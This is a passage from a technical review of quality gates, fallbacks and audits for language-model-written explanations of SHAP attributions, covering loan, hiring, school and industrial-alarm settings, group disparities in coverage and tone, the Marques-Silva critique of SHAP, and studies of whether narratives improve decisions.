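Zytek and colleagues propose showing the usual graph of SHAP values instead when a narrative's grade is too low. The graph needs no additional text and contains the figures themselves. It would suit a data scientist or an experienced loan officer, but an applicant whose narrative failed would get the least accessible explanation, often when the attributions are surprising and most need explaining.

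A system can also withhold the text. Zytek and colleagues describe hiding the narrative from users when its grade falls below a minimum. This works when the narrative is optional, as on a website that estimates house prices and shows the main factors anyway. A lender that refuses a loan usually has to give reasons, and withholding them could break the law where applicants are legally entitled to an explanation.

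Asking a person to rewrite blocked narratives takes time and money. Under the earlier assumptions for the grader in Explingo, with 30% of narratives faulty, the gate would block about 302 of every 1,000. At five minutes each, rewriting them would take about 25 hours. If only 5% were faulty, the gate would block about 75, and rewriting them would take about six hours.

People also make mistakes, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did when they wrote narratives by hand, so an employee's text should go through the same checks as a language model's. People are probably most useful for cases that no template covers and for working out why a type of case keeps failing.

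Sometimes a system can respond to one error without replacing the whole text. Wang proposes an automatic rule for the jet engine diagnoses that understated how serious a problem was. The system should escalate a case if the anomaly score is above 2.0 but the language model rates the severity as low. A mistaken escalation takes some of an engineer's time, but failing to escalate could leave a failing part unnoticed. A lender can handle severity more simply by having code print the risk and the lender's own label for it, such as "high".

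A lender could also try these options in order. It could give the model a specific error report and ask for one rewrite, use the template if the rewrite fails, and send the case to a person only if the template has no suitable branch.

### What fallbacks cost

A template can be accurate and still tell the reader almost nothing. Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, describes a word-guessing game in which a small language model on the player's phone writes three hints for each word. The model was originally meant to choose the word as well, but it often got the number of letters wrong. Oliveira gave it the reason for each rejection, which seemed to work better than repeating the same prompt, but in the end a fixed word list replaced that part of the model's job. If the model fails to write the hints, the game shows these:

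- It is something people know.
- It can be found in everyday life.
- It has five letters (or whatever the number is).

The first two fit almost any common word. Oliveira thinks players of a fast game may not notice the difference. A rejected applicant would notice the equivalent, a letter saying that "several factors in your application affected the decision".

Templates can be specific. Klymenko's always includes two lines of evidence from the detection software, while the two smallest language models rarely quoted a measurement. By that standard, operators who saw the template probably got more information than those who saw a small model's text. Readers may still like a template less, as lay participants did in the experiment by Feustel and colleagues.

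A bug in a template affects every case that uses the faulty line. Suppose the lender replaces its prediction model with one that estimates the chance of repayment instead of the risk of default. Positive SHAP values now count in the applicant's favor. If nobody updates the template, it will describe every helpful factor as raising the risk. A language model might make the same mistake with an outdated prompt, but probably not every time. But a template bug is easier to fix once someone finds it, because the lender can correct one line, identify every applicant who received the faulty text and send them a corrected explanation.

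Fallbacks can also hide a problem with the language model. Suppose an update causes the model to put its JSON inside code markers that the lender's parser cannot read. Every reply then fails the format rule, and every applicant receives the template. Nothing crashes and no applicant sees an error, so the lender could keep paying for the model without noticing that none of its explanations reach applicants.

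The remedy is to record where each explanation came from. Klymenko's system logs whether it was the language model or the template, and which rule failed first. A lender can then set an alert. Suppose it sends 500 explanations a day and normally uses the template for 2% of them, or 10 a day. If cases fail independently, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 3.1,$$

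so a day with 20 or more templates would be more than three standard deviations above normal and worth investigating. If the rate doubled to 4%, about half of all days would trigger the alert. A day with no templates at all should also trigger one. At the normal rate, that would happen by chance about once in 24,000 days, so a fault in the gate would be a much likelier explanation.

The reasons for the failures matter as much as their number. A jump in format errors suggests a change in the language model or the parser. A jump in explanations that reverse the direction of an input's effect could mean that the lender has retrained its prediction model and that some inputs now have surprising effects.

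An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. None of these studies measured how often each group receives templates, but Van den Bulck and colleagues' results suggest the gaps could be wide. If a gate had blocked exactly the employee narratives in which GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important input wrong, 63% of women would have received the template, compared with 30% of men.

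Rewriting might not close this gap. Narratives that fail because an attribution conflicts with common sense can keep failing. In one pupil's case, DeepSeek had not corrected the error after two rewrites with either the error report or the shortened advice. Extractors may also misread surprising directions more often, and the gate would then block more of the same group's faithful narratives.

A correct template is better for these employees than a narrative that gets the main reason wrong. But if the template is vaguer or harder to read, women would receive worse explanations on average, even though the gate applies the same rules to every narrative. A more accurate language model or a better template would reduce the gap.

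A lender or employer can detect such a gap by breaking the fallback rate down by group. Those without data on gender or ethnicity can still compare the rate across input values. In the employee data, this comparison would have shown a higher fallback rate for people with one to five years of experience, because GPT-4o mini nearly always reversed the effect of that value.

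## What can still be wrong with an explanation that passes?

Klymenko's gate accepted 1,296 of 1,300 explanations of industrial alarms. Klymenko read 50 of the accepted texts, ten from each of the five runs, and compared them with the evidence. Forty-six were faithful to the software's verdict and its evidence. Five contained a claim that the evidence did not support.

All four unfaithful texts came from Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smaller models. In three of them, a sensor's readings had become noisier, but the explanation described a bias (a constant offset). In the fourth, the readings had jumped, but the explanation described "bias or drift". The remaining unsupported claim came from the larger Qwen model, which listed every kind of instrument fault to explain a single jump. Klymenko still counted that text as faithful overall.

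The gate missed these errors because its rules check the general cause, here an instrument fault, but not the kind of fault. Klymenko suggests adding a rule to check the kind, which would work only where the evidence names one.

Two more texts from Qwen2.5 7B said a value had been stuck for 40 seconds, when 40 seconds was actually the time the software took to reach its verdict after the first warning sign. The number rule passed them because 40 was in the evidence. Klymenko noted both cases without rating them unfaithful. Counting them would raise the share of faulty texts from 8% to 12%. A designer could prevent this particular mistake by including in the source record only the figures the narrative needs.

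With four errors in 50 texts, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Qwen2.5 7B made all four errors but wrote only 20 of the texts, so the rate also varies by model. Klymenko, who built the system, was the only rater, and someone else might have judged some texts differently.

### Vague texts and wrong verdicts

An explanation can be faithful and still say very little. Eight of the ten audited explanations from Llama 3.2, the smallest model, only restated the definition of the cause. One of its explanations reads "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process", which would fit any alarm with that cause. Only 14% of Llama 3.2's accepted explanations quoted a measurement, compared with 65% of the largest model's.

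A rule that requires an explanation to include at least one measurement would be easy to add. It would reject 224 of Llama 3.2's 260 explanations, so operators would mostly see the template instead. That might be an improvement for that model.

A wrong verdict is much harder to catch. In 26 of the 260 incidents, the detection software picked the wrong cause. Every accepted explanation presented that cause as correct, because the gate would have rejected any explanation that named the true cause.

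Klymenko's results also show why getting a second verdict from a language model would not help much. Given the same evidence without the software's verdict, Qwen2.5 7B named the true cause in 9 of these 26 incidents, and the other three models did so in one each. But Qwen2.5 7B also gave a different answer from the software in 89 of the 234 cases where the software was correct. A system that flagged every disagreement would raise 98 warnings, of which 9 would be justified, and would miss the other 17 wrong verdicts. A useful check on the verdict needs information that the software did not have, such as maintenance logs or readings from neighbouring sensors.

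### Reasons that are not in the record

An explanation that passes may still do harm if it gives reasons that the source record can neither confirm nor refute. For example, if a narrative about the invented loan adds that "long loans show poor planning", the applicant may read this as the lender's opinion of their character.

Perplexity scores detected reasons that researchers had made unreasonable by hand, but not the unreasonable reasons in narratives written from inverted SHAP tables. The extent of this failure varied by model.

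Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured the perplexity of the reasons the models gave, where lower is better. For ordinary narratives, the average was between 74 and 103, depending on the model and the run. With the inverted tables, it fell by 12 to 18 points for Llama 3 70B and by 4 to 16 for Mistral Large, so both models' reasons scored better when the tables were false. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the change ranged from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 14.

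If asked why scoring five goals hurt a team's chances of an award, a language model might answer that no single player stands out when many players score. That sentence is unsurprising, so its perplexity is low. Unusual wording and bad spelling also raise perplexity, but neither affects whether a reason is sound.

A better plausibility score would not solve the problem, because a plausible reason may not be the actual reason for the prediction. "A longer loan leaves more time for things to go wrong" may well be true, but the prediction model only learned that long loans and defaults went together in its training data, not why they did.

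A lender can control which reasons appear. An extractor like the one Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues built can pick out the reasons in a narrative, and code can then reject any that are not on a list approved by the lender's staff. The extractor will misclassify a few. In a random sample of 50 extracted reasons, three were statements about the data. The lender could also ban reasons entirely, but the text would then read more like a table.

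### When a statement about the model becomes a statement about the world

The faithful loan narrative says that the loan's length "raised the estimate". With a small change of wording, the sentence makes a different claim:

| Sentence | Subject of the claim | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| "The 48-month term raised the estimate." | The model's calculation for this applicant | The source record |
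| "With an 18-month term, the estimate would have been lower." | The model's output for a different application | Running the model again |
| "The 48-month term makes you more likely to default." | The borrower | A study of borrowers |

An extractor that looks for the direction of each input's effect would find a positive effect of loan length in both the first and third sentences, so both would pass.

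The third sentence may still be false. People who ask for long loans may have less money to spare, and that could be why they default. Shortening the loan could then make default more likely by raising the monthly payments. Ignoring interest, a loan of 4,800 euros costs 100 euros a month over 48 months and 267 euros a month over 18. The model might predict a lower risk for the shorter loan while the borrower's actual risk went up. An applicant who followed the narrative as advice would then be worse off.

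Some business researchers mistakenly treat SHAP values as evidence of what customers want, although the values describe only a model's predictions. Sarpong and Commey accept that one version of SHAP can support causal reasoning about a model, but only under the implicit assumption that each input can change independently of the others. Loan data violate this assumption, because changing the length of a loan also changes the monthly payment unless the amount changes too.

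Further checks can close part of this gap. To check a claim about a different application, the lender can run the prediction model on that application and compare the result. To limit causal wording, the lender can instruct the language model to write only about "the estimate" and have the extractor record whether each claim concerns the model or the borrower. Nobody seems to have measured how reliably an extractor can make this distinction. If a narrative needs a claim about borrowers, the evidence has to come from outside the system, such as from a trial in which the lender varied the terms it offered.

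### Differences in coverage between groups

Each narrative can be accurate while some groups consistently get less explanation than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues found 34 significant differences in coverage, and half of them involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that was most accurate on directions and ranks.

All five models mentioned nearly all of the top three inputs, so they differed in what else they included. The clearest example is the disclaimer about race and gender that Claude Sonnet 4.6 added to some law school narratives, most often those for Hispanic applicants (60%). Van den Bulck and colleagues found that relabelling the non-white applicants as white, and changing nothing else, cut the share of narratives with a disclaimer from 38% to 10%.

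Because the disclaimers took up space, narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the inputs outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, compared with 28.0% when it did not. A lender or school could avoid this by using code to add the same disclaimer below every narrative, outside the word limit.

In its explanations about pupils, GPT-4o mini mentioned the pupil's health in 27.9% of cases where the health was poor and in 1.8% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the prediction model had not used it. A gate can catch these claims with the rule against citing inputs that the prediction model did not use.

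Some differences between the narratives for women and men are legitimate. Models were more likely to mention applicants' undergraduate grades when these were above average, as women's more often were. Changing the label on men's profiles to female did not have the same effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned grades in 13% of those narratives, compared with 54% for actual women. Van den Bulck and colleagues regard mentioning a woman's strong grades as personalisation, because it comes from her record, not her gender.

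### Differences in tone

To measure tone, Van den Bulck and colleagues counted positive words ($n_{pos}$) and negative words ($n_{neg}$) from a published list and calculated

$$S = \frac{n_{pos} - n_{neg}}{n_{pos} + n_{neg}},$$

which is 1 if all the listed words in a narrative are positive and −1 if all are negative. Six differences were statistically significant. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls about their school results, with averages of 0.37 and 0.44. The gap disappeared when the prompt left out the pupil's sex, and relabelling girls as boys lowered their average from 0.44 to 0.36.

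Age had a similar effect. GPT-4o mini's narratives for older credit applicants fell from 0.04 to −0.03 when the prompt gave the applicant's age as 25. Mistral Large's narratives for younger pupils fell from 0.42 to 0.29 when the prompt included their age.

These differences are small. In a narrative with 20 words from the list, replacing one positive word with a negative one changes the score by 0.1, so the gap between boys and girls is less than one word per narrative. The measure is also crude, because the list was developed for product reviews and counts "risk" as negative even when it is only part of the predicted outcome's name, "bad credit risk". The study did not test the narratives on readers, so it is unknown whether pupils would notice the difference.

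Ministral 14B wrote more negatively about women's credit profiles than men's, even when the prompt labelled the women's profiles as men's. Women in the sample were more likely to have a negative checking balance (48% against 30%), which the model tended to describe harshly, for example as "a red flag". Most of the difference in tone remains unexplained.

A gate that checks one narrative at a time cannot find differences between groups. An organisation has to compare many narratives, ideally after generating each one three times, with the protected attributes (such as race, sex and age) disclosed, then withheld, then swapped. Leaving these attributes out of the prompt removed most of the differences in coverage and tone, but sign errors still affected some groups more than others. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 without protected attributes showed no significant difference between groups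 on any measure. With 100 people per dataset, the tests could have missed smaller differences.

### The main criticism of SHAP

All these checks assume the attributions are right. *Explainability is Not a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2024) is the best-known challenge to that assumption. It constructs simple models for which correctly computed SHAP values point to the wrong inputs.

In one example, a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model's inputs are whether the student is in the honours programme, whether they come from an urban household, and their field of study (humanities, arts or sciences).

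| Student | Predicted activities |
|---|---|
| Any honours student | 1 |
| Not honours, arts, urban household | 7 |
| Not honours, arts, non-urban household | 4 |
| Not honours, humanities or sciences | 0 |

An honours student from an urban household who studies sciences gets a prediction of 1. Honours status is enough to determine this, so a different household or field would not change the prediction.

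The SHAP value of honours status is the weighted sum of the changes below. The expected prediction is the average over all combinations of the unknown inputs, each counted equally.

| Already known | Expected before | Expected after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Urban household | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/3 |

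The weighted changes add up to zero. Learning that the student is in the honours programme lowers the expectation while an arts degree is still possible, and raises it once the field is known to be sciences. The other two SHAP values are +0.08 for the household and −0.50 for the field. Additivity holds, because 1.42 + 0 + 0.08 − 0.50 = 1.

A narrative that matched these values would pass every grounding check, and the student would read in it that studying sciences was the main reason for the prediction and that honours status had no effect.

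The ranking also depends on the model's predictions for students quite unlike this one. If the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme were 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7, honours status would have the largest SHAP value, even though the predictions for honours students would not change.

This example is extreme. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no model with four yes-or-no inputs and found none in which every important input scored zero and every unimportant input had a nonzero score. But at least one milder problem on their list occurred in more than 99% of these models.

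### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that SHAP values divide up the difference between the prediction and an average, whereas Marques-Silva and Huang ask which inputs are enough to guarantee the prediction. On this view, a zero means only that the effects of honours status cancel out across the possible orders of adding the inputs. *Null importance* (2026) also points out that contributions to a SHAP value can cancel, and that the meaning of a zero depends on how the expected prediction is defined.

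In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) say they cannot imagine a meaning for Shapley values that would not mislead people when a decisive input gets a value of zero. They have a point about narrative explanations, because a zero can hide large effects that cancel. A data scientist may know this, but a student who reads "your honours status had no effect" will not.

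Another objection is that the examples are artificial. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, accept that their earlier examples could seem artificial and look for more realistic ones. Their later paper, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), includes a model with continuous inputs and outputs and no sudden jumps, in which the decisive input again gets a score of zero and the other gets 0.5. They still built the formula for the purpose, so it shows that the problem can occur in such models but not how often it does.

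Defenders also appeal to experience. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, writes in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* that different explanation methods have usually given him "a quite coherent picture" of a model, though he admits that this evidence is anecdotal. Others cite the popularity of SHAP and the discoveries made with it. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour.

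For some models, the values have a clear meaning. In a linear model with independent inputs, each SHAP value is the input's coefficient times its distance from the average:

$$\phi_i = b_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

If every extra month added 0.4 percentage points to the estimated risk, a 48-month loan would get 0.4 × (48 − 18) = 12 points. A narrative's claim that an 18-month loan would have lowered the estimate by 12 points would then be correct. Such a claim can be wrong when the effect of one input depends on another, as it does in the college example and in most random forests.

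Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the expected prediction with a simpler test. A set of inputs scores 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not, and these scores are then averaged in the usual way. In the college example, honours status gets 1 and the other inputs get 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of flower measurements, between 0.31 and 0.37 on a census dataset, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", a description that fits the digit results much better than the flower results.

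With the alternative, no score can be negative, because fixing more inputs can never make a guaranteed prediction less certain. An applicant therefore could not learn from a narrative based on these scores that a good credit history had helped.

### Testing the attributions against the model

A lender can test its own attributions without settling this dispute by changing one input at a time, rerunning the prediction model, and comparing the results with the SHAP values. Of the four such changes for the honours student, only removing the honours status changes the prediction from 1 to 0. Changing the household or choosing either of the other fields leaves it at 1. These results clearly conflict with the SHAP values, and the lender could send such cases to a person.

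For a credit model with 17 inputs, replacing each value in turn with the average for approved applicants takes 17 extra predictions, and testing every pair takes another 136. This is far fewer than an exhaustive search needs, but it can miss effects that appear only when three or more values change together, and some of the altered applications may be unrealistic.

The lender should also record which version of SHAP it uses, because versions can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose a model looks only at the checking balance and returns a risk of 40% if it is low and 10% if it is not. Half of all applicants have a low balance, and exactly the same people have low savings. For an applicant with both, the two main versions give these values:

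| Version of SHAP | Checking balance | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | +7.5 points | +7.5 points |
| Interventional | +15 points | 0 |

The conditional version credits savings because knowing them reveals the balance. The interventional version breaks the link between the two inputs and credits only the balance, which the model uses. The explanation "Your low savings raised the estimate" would match the conditional values and contradict the interventional ones. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who reports such values name the version. The interventional version is the safer choice here for a narrative about how the model reached its estimate, since the model did not use savings.

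### Do good narratives lead to better decisions?

Even a faithful narrative based on sound attributions may not help anyone. Lukassen and colleagues tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives for 60 weeks, and the same two models then acted as the readers. They made 2,730 judgments across five experiments and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. In the table, the readers without a narrative still saw the inputs, the forecast and the SHAP values.

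| Task | Correct without narrative (%) | Correct with narrative (%) | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7 | 39.2 | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0 | 47.9 | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3 | 57.9 | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after seeing five examples | 36.4 | 40.5 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
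| Judge whether a forecast is reliable, normal inputs | 95.0 | 98.3 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable, altered inputs | 30.0 | 15.0 | 3.82 | 3.89 |

None of the first four experiments showed a significant gain in accuracy, but this is limited evidence against narratives because the estimates are imprecise enough to allow for a moderate benefit and the readers were bad at judging the size of the error. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had a "medium" error, so a reader who always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time, slightly more often than the language models were in either of the first two experiments. A narrative about SHAP values also contains little that would help with this task, since the values describe how a model reached its forecast, not how wrong the forecast is.

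The placebo experiment tested whether the narrative's content mattered by giving some readers a narrative about a different week. These readers were right in 45.8% of cases and had an average confidence of 3.90, and neither figure differed significantly from the results with the correct narrative. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that merely having a text raises confidence. The results are consistent with this, but the effect is only about a tenth of a point, and the rise with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, most of the rise in confidence came from adding SHAP values and accuracy figures, and the narrative's own contribution was not significant.

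The most worrying result came from altered inputs. The researchers changed the figures for past electricity use so that cold weeks looked low and warm weeks looked high. The forecasts and SHAP values followed from these false figures, and the narratives described them faithfully. The readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. With narratives, they also raised fewer false alarms about normal forecasts, so the narratives seem to have made them more willing to call any forecast reliable.

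A grounding check would have passed these narratives because they agreed with the record. Lukassen and colleagues suggest a separate warning, computed by code and shown before the narrative, when the inputs look unlike the training data. Low electricity use is normal in summer, so a program that compared each figure with its usual range over the whole year could miss a low figure in January. To catch it, the program would have to compare the figure with those from other winters.

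### Evidence from human readers

Language models are an imperfect substitute for people, and Lukassen and colleagues call for studies with human readers as the next step. They suspect that fluent text would sway people even more, but they did not test this.

In *Tell Me a Story!*, narratives helped readers summarise a model's decisions. That is useful to an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused a loan. But the existing studies with people, including this one, did not measure whether an explanation helps readers notice a wrong decision, as a loan officer would need to do if the refusal was a mistake.

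Research on charts and other explanations gives some reason to doubt that an explanation that passes will help people make better decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's wrong recommendations and did not improve how well the person and the system performed together. In another 2021 study, by Jesus and colleagues, people who saw SHAP or LIME explanations made less accurate decisions than people who saw only the data.

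A lender could run its own test with past loans whose outcomes it knows. Some loan officers would see the prediction and the data, and others would also see the narrative. The lender would count how many of the model's mistakes each group caught. Applicants need a different test, such as asking them to name the factor that counted most against them and to spot a wrong entry in their own record. If narratives make officers too trusting, the lender could ask them to write down their own judgment before they see the narrative.
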